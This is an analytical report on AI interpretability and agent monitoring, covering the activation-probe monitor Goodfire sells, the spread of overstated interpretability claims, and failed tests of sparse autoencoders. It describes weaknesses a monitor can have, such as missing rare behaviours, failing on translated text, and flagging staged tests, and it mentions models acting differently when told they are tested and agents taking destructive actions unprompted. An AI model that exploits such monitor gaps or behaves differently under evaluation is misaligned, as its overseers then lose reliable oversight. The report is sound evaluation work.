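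However, the second model also dismisses some real attacks. In this example, the whole system catches 837 of 1,000 malicious sessions, or 84%, and the 93% figure covers only the first stage. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes the same criticism of Anthropic's figures for its internal monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and the company doesn't report how many reach a human reviewer.

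The second model's task is also harder than it sounds, because the harmless sessions it receives are the ones the probe mistook for attacks. These will include a lot of legitimate security work, and a reviewer that dismisses 95% of ordinary sessions may dismiss far fewer of them. If the second model reads only the transcript, it may also dismiss sessions that look innocent in the text but suspicious in the activations, which are the ones a customer would buy a probe to catch.

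A customer should also ask whether flagged sessions keep running while the second model reviews them. Stopping every flagged session immediately would interrupt 54,945 harmless ones, at least briefly, while letting them all run would allow attacks to continue until the review is complete.

### What the price comparison leaves open

Goodfire put the cost of its monitor at about $185 per million exchanges, against $5,420 and $200,000 for two external monitors. By these figures, it is 29 times cheaper than one and about 1,080 times cheaper than the other. A large saving is believable because a probe adds so little computation, but its size depends heavily on the choice of competitor.

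The 93% and 5.5% figures are for Goodfire's monitor only. A buyer also needs both rates for the two external monitors, measured on the same sessions, because a monitor that is cheaper to run can cost more overall once false alarms are investigated. Suppose an average session has 50 exchanges. Monitoring a million sessions would then cost about $9,000 with Goodfire's probe and $271,000 with the cheaper external monitor. Now suppose the external monitor catches just as many attacks but flags only 0.5% of harmless sessions. If 1 in 1,000 sessions contains an attack, the external monitor would raise about 50,000 fewer false alarms. It would then cost less overall if each false alarm costs more than about $5 to investigate.

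But the external monitors could easily be less accurate than the probe as well as more expensive, in which case Goodfire has undersold its product. We can't tell which is true from the prices alone.

The cost also depends on whether the $185 includes the second model. If that model reviews only the 5.6% of traffic that the probe flags, it would add about $300 per million exchanges at the cheaper external monitor's price, or about $11,200 at the expensive one's. Even at the higher price, the combined system would cost about one-eighteenth as much as running the expensive monitor on everything. This comparison is more realistic than the one with $185, and it still strongly supports Goodfire's two-stage design.

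### What an outside test would add

Goodfire disclosed a lot by the standards of this market. It published a paper before the launch and reported both catches and false alarms for a named model. A buyer who understands base rates can therefore do all of the arithmetic above, which most vendors don't make possible. But Goodfire makes the monitor, so an outsider could start by supplying test sessions that the company didn't choose.

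Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* gives a reason to expect a drop on such sessions. The lab, which belongs to a security vendor, tried three ways of detecting an agent's destructive actions before they happened. Each worked only on data similar enough to the detector's training data. Zenity Labs adds that studies reporting success usually skip one of two checks, either whether the detector still works on new agents and domains or whether the feature it reads actually drives the behaviour. Goodfire's monitor, which only has to raise an alarm, can do without the second check but not without the first. (How well such detectors have travelled in general is a question for a later section.)

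An outside test should also account for the effect of staged sessions. Real attacks are rare, so the malicious sessions in a test are likely to be staged, and a model may represent that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 behaved very differently when told it was being tested, and Goodfire counts recognising an evaluation among the signs of reward hacking. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting that a session is artificial, and then do worse on a real attack. Testers can check for this by staging harmless sessions in the same style. If the monitor flags those much more often than real harmless traffic, it is partly detecting the staging.

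The effect of session length on false positives also needs checking. If the monitor flags a session whenever a single exchange crosses the threshold, longer sessions are more likely to be flagged. A 5.5% false-positive rate on sessions of 50 exchanges would mean a rate of about 0.11% per exchange, assuming that false alarms occur independently. A harmless session of 500 exchanges would then have a 43% chance of being flagged. As agents take on longer tasks, a customer could see the false-positive rate rise even if the monitor stayed the same.

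The most useful single measure of a commercial monitor would be the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts it sends to human review, which GovAI recommends that AI companies report for their own monitoring. This figure reflects the combined effect of the probe, the threshold and the second model. A customer could measure it without Goodfire's help by planting attacks among a week of ordinary sessions and counting how many reach a human reviewer, along with how many harmless sessions do.

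## How do claims change as the press, investors and lobbyists repeat them?

Few customers read the research behind a safety product. They are more likely to hear about it from a news story, an investor or a lobbyist, and the wording may change along the way. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay on how readable neural networks are, and within a day one of its figures appeared in a headline as a statement about AI in general. Both cases are documented well enough to compare the wording at each step.

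### The black box, "resolved"

In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, Andreessen Horowitz argued against rules that would restrict open-source AI. Among other points in favour of open models, the firm said they give academics "an unbounded laboratory". Safety advocates had objected that nobody can see how a model reaches its conclusions. The firm replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

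The same passage appeared in a November 2023 letter to President Biden. Its signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and the programmer John Carmack.

That year's research suggested the opposite. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two of the main results. A project he had started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. At Anthropic, researchers scored the neurons of a small model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic did extract readable features from that model with an SAE, which may be the advance the firm had in mind. But the model had one layer, while the largest version of Llama 2, a leading open model at the time, had 80.

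The firm's conclusion wouldn't have followed even if the research had succeeded, because reading a model doesn't ensure its integrity. An engineer who finds a backdoor still has to remove it. Anyone can examine an open model's activations, which is a real advantage. The firm could truthfully have written that open models make interpretability research possible, but it wrote that the research had already solved the problem.

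By June 2024, seven months after the White House received the letter, Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had conceded that the claim was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter.

### Do the laboratories share the blame?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in May 2024 that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to the misconception. Anthropic had just published a paper that applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to one of its commercial models. Casper praised the experiments but was beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. The paper gave striking examples but did not show that SAEs were better than other methods at any practical task. Yet Anthropic summarized the work with sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models".

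Casper had made ten predictions about what the paper would do, each with a probability, and gave the paper a score of −0.74. A prediction with probability p added 1 − p to the score if the paper did the thing and subtracted p if it didn't, so the score is the number of things the paper did minus the sum of the probabilities. The paper did three of the ten, and Casper's probabilities implied 3.74, so it fell short of his expectations by less than one item. That shortfall is weak support for a charge of safety washing. The missing items are better evidence, above all a demonstration that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

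Several readers thought Casper was blaming the wrong company. One pointed out that Anthropic had never called interpretability solved, and that its own Chris Olah had just told The New York Times that many challenges remained. Another thought the investment firm had lied, in which case Anthropic's publicity wouldn't matter. Carmack's explanation suggests that he, at least, was careless rather than dishonest. Others defended the paper itself, arguing that only a large laboratory could test whether the method worked on a large model.

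Casper agreed that Olah and colleagues were good at acknowledging what remained to be done. But he replied that when people in government believe interpretability is solved, we have to ask where they got the idea. He thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their sentences are harder to misuse, though he admitted this was an annoying thing to ask.

The letter to Biden came six months before the paper that Casper was criticising, so only Anthropic's earlier announcements could have influenced it. According to Casper, those announcements routinely added that more work remained before interpretability was solved. The letter's claim that interpretability was "resolved" left out that caveat, and the firm behind the letter is responsible for the omission.

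Still, Casper is right that some sentences are easy to misuse. Olah also told the Times that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", and a lobbyist could quote that and leave out the words about remaining challenges. The sentence about SAEs would be harder to misuse if it named the model and gave the share of features that anyone had checked.

### A working hypothesis with a confident title

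Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* came out on 15 October 2026, a week after Goodfire launched its agent monitors. He calls it "a working hypothesis" and an informal research essay, but neither description appears in the title.

In the essay, Cammarata argues against superposition, the usual explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs and the main reason for training SAEs. He thinks researchers can study the neurons directly. He is partly disputing his own earlier work, since he and Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that became a standard example of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

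He offers another explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and develops others from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

The strongest evidence comes from vision models. Cammarata and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix unrelated things, but in the small versions a single car neuron covered many kinds of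 car.

His figures for language models are more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative. In a footnote, he says the share depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as a single function. He had removed the overall score from a draft, but put a rough number back because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

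The roughly fifty-fold ratio between the 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 means very little as a measure of how much more researchers now understand, because the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. The small remainder also matters, since a hidden harmful behaviour would need only a few poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, and 2% of those poles is about 65,000.

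### From one layer to all of AI

The day after the essay appeared, the Chinese technology site Leiphone covered it at length, and the portal Sina also carried the article. The article's headline, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao 高, 2026), means roughly "Overturning everything! Nick Cammarata's long essay declares that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible."

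The article is much more careful than its headline. Gao limits the 99 to 100% figure to the last layer of the vision models tested, and explains that "clean" doesn't mean one job per neuron. He also describes a superposition experiment in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons stayed readable but each covered more, so one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

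The headline applied the essay's highest figure, which came from one layer of one kind of image model, to AI as a whole. Cammarata's estimate for language models, which most readers will take "AI" to mean, was lower and preliminary. The phrase "not a black box" also repeats the claim that Casado and Carmack had withdrawn two years earlier.

MIT Technology Review published its account on 19 October, under the headline "'We were looking at it wrong': The explosive claim that's upended the AI world". The article included some enthusiastic reactions, one of which called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. It also gave space to three sceptics, whose replies *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises:

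- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%, and thought that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much.

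Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they refer to different things. Labelling every neuron in a network doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Even 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, and far more larger groups, so the labels leave most of the possible interactions unexplained. Hilton's figure is best read as a rough judgement, and it would be a mistake to repeat it as a measurement.

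Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and wasn't a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This concedes part of Hilton's point. Potts's term "hunch" seems too harsh for the vision work, where Cammarata retrained networks and reported what happened, but fairer for the language models, on which he had not yet published technical results.

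### What later work found

Those results came on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, were all at Goodfire.

The team first switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and a neuron that detects Colorado would be harder to test against passages about Utah.

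Another test is more convincing because it involves cause and effect. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. The guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair, so the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when they fire strongly.

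Tigges and colleagues also make more cautious claims than the essay does. They conclude that neurons are "more interpretable than previously assumed" and acknowledge that some have several unrelated functions. According to the essay, the paper would include more about models as large as Kimi K3, with trillions of parameters, but the paper's main results come from a model with 35 billion.

An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), then tested how the first result varies across 23 open models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, it measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, so anyone tracing how the largest model produced a single word would have about twenty times as many neurons to examine than in the smallest. The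 share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which seems to support Goodfire, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total.

The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% (the share left after removing 92.2%) leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The correction is useful, but the post's title is as overconfident as Cammarata's. Having many active neurons doesn't make any one of them hard to interpret, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the labelling study that would test the 90% figure.

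Research at Anthropic gave the essay more support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A careless headline could easily turn this into a claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning, but the result doesn't show that, because a neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, so the study isn't fully independent, but its researchers did much to popularise SAEs and had no obvious reason to favour neurons.

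The second part of that study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), matters more to someone buying a monitor. In it, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is such a classifier, so readable neurons won't necessarily lead to better monitors.

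The essay is also less relevant to probes than its title suggests. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer revises and that probes usually read. If Linsefors is right, the activations that most monitors read could still have this problem even if neurons don't. All of these tests used open models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, although some of the work will probably carry over.

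### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

On 16 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks began in the summer, before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have started them. But Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

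Altman's interest in Goodfire isn't evidence that neurons are clean. OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire's staff or tools, and Altman may have seen unpublished results. But readers may assume that nobody would consider paying $5 billion for a company without checking its science. Even if OpenAI did check, customers can't see what it found.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on the day of the report, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside assessors that will "independently evaluate" the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. But Goodfire may have a stake in the result because it has discussed selling itself to OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the purchase talks are an obvious first case for applying them.

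Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. A reader who remembers the pledge could easily assume from the announcement that OpenAI has kept it.

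### Lost hedges, wider scope and hypotheses told as results

| Original | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Readable features in a one-layer model | Recent advances have "resolved" the black-box problem (Andreessen Horowitz) | Wider scope; an early result told as a solution |
| 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer of an improved vision model | 99% of neurons, and AI is "not a black box" (headline of Gao) | Wider scope |
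| Roughly 90% of neuron poles in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron poles (inneratom-ai) | Lost hedge; wider scope |
| "A working hypothesis" | Three kinds of architecture have already proved the theory general (article by Gao) | A hypothesis told as a result |
| "Normal science" on a network's neurons and circuits | Alignment can finally become "normal science" (an OpenAI researcher, quoted by Gao) | Wider scope |

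Of these changes, widened scope probably harms customers most. Someone who reads "99% of neurons" has no reason to suspect that the figure describes one layer of an image model, whereas a reader who sees "99%" without its hedge may still wonder how certain it is. Repeating a claim about interpretability as a claim about alignment widens the scope even further, because researchers could understand a model's goals perfectly without knowing how to change them.

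Repetition doesn't always inflate a claim. *Media Monitor* summarised the "explosive claim" under a headline that AI models "may be easier to understand", which is closer to the essay than the original headline was. Seyfferth (2026) kept both important hedges in the German headline *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*, which translates as "OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, according to a report".

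In the Cammarata case, much of the change was between the title and the text of the same document. Cammarata's title leaves out "working hypothesis", Gao's headline leaves out the layer that his article specifies, and inneratom-ai's title denies more than its experiment tested. Readers can find the limits in the text of all three. The officials who received the 2023 letter could not look up the limits of its claim about the black box, because the sentence named no model, method or paper.

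## Which interpretability results failed when others tested them?

Several well-known interpretability results did badly when other researchers tested them, although few were simply false. Some failed to replicate. More often, the result was real, but a simpler or random method did as well, or the result didn't mean what people had thought. The difference matters to customers because a detector that loses to a simpler one still detects things, whereas an explanation of a model is worthless if it would look just as good for a model that had learned nothing.

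Most of the tests concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the method behind Goodfire's Ember, but the problem is older.

### Two early warnings

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change drastically. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same map even after the team had randomised the upper layers, because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. The maps were reproducible, but the test changed how they should be interpreted. A radiologist who saw a tumour outlined on such a map could not conclude that the model had used the tumour to reach its answer.

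Researchers had tried to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They corrupted the model's input, restored the activations one layer at a time, and noted which layer brought back the right answer. Editing the weights at that layer made the model give a new answer, which seemed to confirm the location. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits at other layers often worked equally well, and that the location test was almost no help in choosing where to edit. Again the interpretation changed, because the edits worked but didn't show where the fact was stored. This matters little to a customer who only wants a different answer, but an auditor can't infer from a successful edit that a model no longer holds some dangerous knowledge.

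### How many true features does an SAE find?

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four leading SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

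The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is explained variance. If the activations' average squared distance is 100 from their mean and 29 from the SAE's reconstructions of them, the SAE explains 71% of the variance. All four designs reached about 71% when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

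An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features because many combinations of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions end up near the same point, just as many sets of dishes can add up to the same restaurant bill. Training rewards the SAE for accurate reconstruction, whether or not it uses the right features.

The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. In the simulation, feature frequency ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 300,000. The missing features matter for safety because the behaviours a monitor has to catch, such as an agent planting a backdoor, are presumably near the rare end of that range.

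This simulation assumes that superposition is true and that features occur independently. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so SAEs don't always fail. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 features under the same conditions but still explained about 67% of the variance. At the least, this shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

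### Trained against partly random

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. An SAE's encoder determines which items are active, and its decoder holds the direction that each item adds to the reconstruction. The team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random decoder directions, the second had decoder directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start, and the third had a fixed, random encoder. The rest of each SAE was trained as usual.

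Besides reconstruction, the researchers compared three scores:

- **Interpretability.** A language model uses an automatically written description of an item to guess which of 100 passages activate it, when half of them do. The best partly random version scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.
- **Sparse probing.** The researchers pick the one item that best separates texts with some concept, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, and classify new texts using that item alone. The accuracies were 0.69 and 0.72, again compared with 0.5 for guessing.
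- **Causal editing.** The researchers swap values in the SAE so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the success at leaving other facts alone. The partly random version scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states in its ICML abstract that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. This overstates the result, because the near-ties come from different baselines. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

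| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No random version matched the trained SAEs on every task. The random decoder did well at probing, but its editing score of 0.55 was close to what an edit that did nothing would get. Such an edit would score about 0.5, the average of about 0 for the intended change and about 1 for leaving other facts alone. Across all the layers and models in the main comparison, trained SAEs were significantly better than random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs of each version.

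The near-random decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction of length 1 can still have a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the scores fell only slightly when the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to at most about 0.31. The editing score went from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

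Trained SAEs beat random ones, but by much less than they should if these scores measured how well an SAE had found a model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues call this a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. A vendor that reports an interpretability score of 0.90 has shown little until it also reports the score of a partly random version.

Korznikov and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that TopK's success in the simulation was an artefact of the simple setup. They point out that random versions of TopK also did well on real activations, but they measured this only with scores that they had just shown to be poor at telling good SAEs from bad ones.

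### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained ordinary SAEs on both the original and the randomised models, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe a sample of 100 items from each SAE.

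Among the larger models, descriptions for the randomised versions predicted when an item was active about as well as those for the trained versions, so the test often couldn't detect a lack of learning. Scores did fall to near chance when the researchers replaced every input token with fresh noise, which shows that the test could detect a lack of structure.

The likely reason is that text has structure before a model processes it. A word like "serendipitous" appears rarely and always as the same token. A random network has learned nothing about the word, but it scrambles the token's numbers in a consistent way, so an SAE can still learn a feature that fires on it. A language model will label this feature correctly and predict almost perfectly when it fires.

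Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured how many tokens activate each item. In trained models, items at later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores also separated trained from randomised models better when the models were small, consistent with an earlier Anthropic result on a one-layer model. SAEs therefore do pick up something a model has learned, but the study changed how the average score is interpreted.

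A safety tool could easily rely on a feature labelled "deception" that fires only on words like "lie" and "trick". That feature would get an excellent interpretability score but miss an agent that deceives people without using those words.

### SAEs as detectors

A feature might be useful for detection even if nobody can prove it is real. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, including spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared probes built from SAE features with five ordinary methods that read the same activations directly.

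The researchers imagined an engineer who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on fresh data. If SAEs are useful, adding SAE probes to the engineer's options should improve the results. The engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping some labels. On average, SAE probes didn't help under these conditions either, though their readable features might plausibly have steered the probe away from accidental patterns.

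SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature apparently responded to the English phrase rather than its meaning. A monitor like that would be a serious problem for a company whose customers speak several languages.

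SAE probes did worse than a baseline in this study, which also comes closest here to a failed replication. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of their datasets. They then copied more of Anthropic's setup, in which the probe uses each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token, and the figure rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probe still used only the last token. When it could use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%, which suggests that much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

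Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't repeat Anthropic's test exactly, because it used a single dataset that they couldn't get. SAEs may really have done better on that dataset, but the more general claim that SAEs make better detectors failed.

### SAEs as steering tools

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark for detection and steering that uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall.

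| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction (prompting) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.62 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.16 | 0.92 |
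| Counting words | not applicable | 0.91 |

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did much worse than simple baselines at both steering models and detecting concepts. Prompting won 94.5% of the steering comparisons with SAEs, counting ties as half a win. The detection failure was largely due to the features' labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.92. But someone with labelled examples can train an ordinary probe, which did slightly better at 0.94, or count words, which did almost as well. Choosing features this way also didn't improve steering.

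Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically written labels explain part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching SAE features to the tags people put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site they used and tuned the steering strength for each feature. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* on several of the sites, but it still lost to prompting.

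The reply shows that bad labels made SAEs look worse than they are. It is weaker evidence that SAEs now equal fine-tuning, because the LoRA score comes from the original test, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier and that LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and looked for tags that fitted them well, whereas a customer starts with a behaviour to control and may find that the SAE has no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in production, and see more value in it for research.

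### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested a huge number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. A dead salmon in this sense is a system that certainly lacks the mechanism a researcher is looking for, but the researcher's method still returns an explanation for it. The saliency maps and the randomised Pythia models are both examples. The paper adds another in which BERT, an older language model, was given random weights and run on 300 film reviews. Many patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive.

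The proposed remedy is a statistical test. A researcher runs the method on the trained model and on many versions with random weights, then counts how many random versions do at least as well. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of random versions plus one. If a probe reaches 85% accuracy on the trained model and none of 20 random versions matches it, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If two do, it is 3/21, or 0.14, and the researcher can't claim the probe found something the model learned.

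The paper compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't significantly beat the probes on random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did so only in the middle layers. BERT surely learned something about language in its other layers too. But sentiment probes can also work on a random network, because words like "awful" give away the sentiment of a review and the network passes along enough information about the words for a probe to use.

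A monitor can fail this test and still work, since customers don't care whether the model had to learn the signal the probe reads. But if a probe does equally well on a random network, an ordinary text classifier would probably work too. That would undermine the main argument for reading activations, which is that they reveal information missing from the model's output.

Outperforming a random network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The paper considers it a bigger problem when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same answer. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. More data of the same kind won't settle this, but switching off both at once would. The paper recommends reporting all the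 explanations, along with the uncertainty, until an experiment distinguishes between them.

### What can be said for the field, and for SAEs

Chris Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench* and was among the sceptics of Cammarata's essay, still defends interpretability as a whole. He thinks its researchers worry about their methods more than researchers in any other part of AI, and that the field is in no worse shape than the rest. In his view, SAEs are only one of its tools, and their failures are a bad reason to give up on the others. He also thinks four years is far too short to judge the goal of fully reverse-engineering a large model, which might take 40 years or 400. He says the structure researchers find in random networks doesn't carry over to new cases, so a demanding test on new cases can expose it.

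This is a reasonable defence of a research programme. Potts works on rival methods and gains nothing by protecting SAEs, though he has a stake in the field's reputation. The defence is less reassuring to customers, who are buying a tool this year.

SAEs seem to help when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences marked a quarter of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the SAE feature did better than an ordinary probe, which had learned from the bad labels. The ordinary probe could also reveal that labels were wrong, but the SAE's ready-made descriptions made the problem easy to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues also list a few earlier successes, including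 one in which SAE features were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data was scarce.

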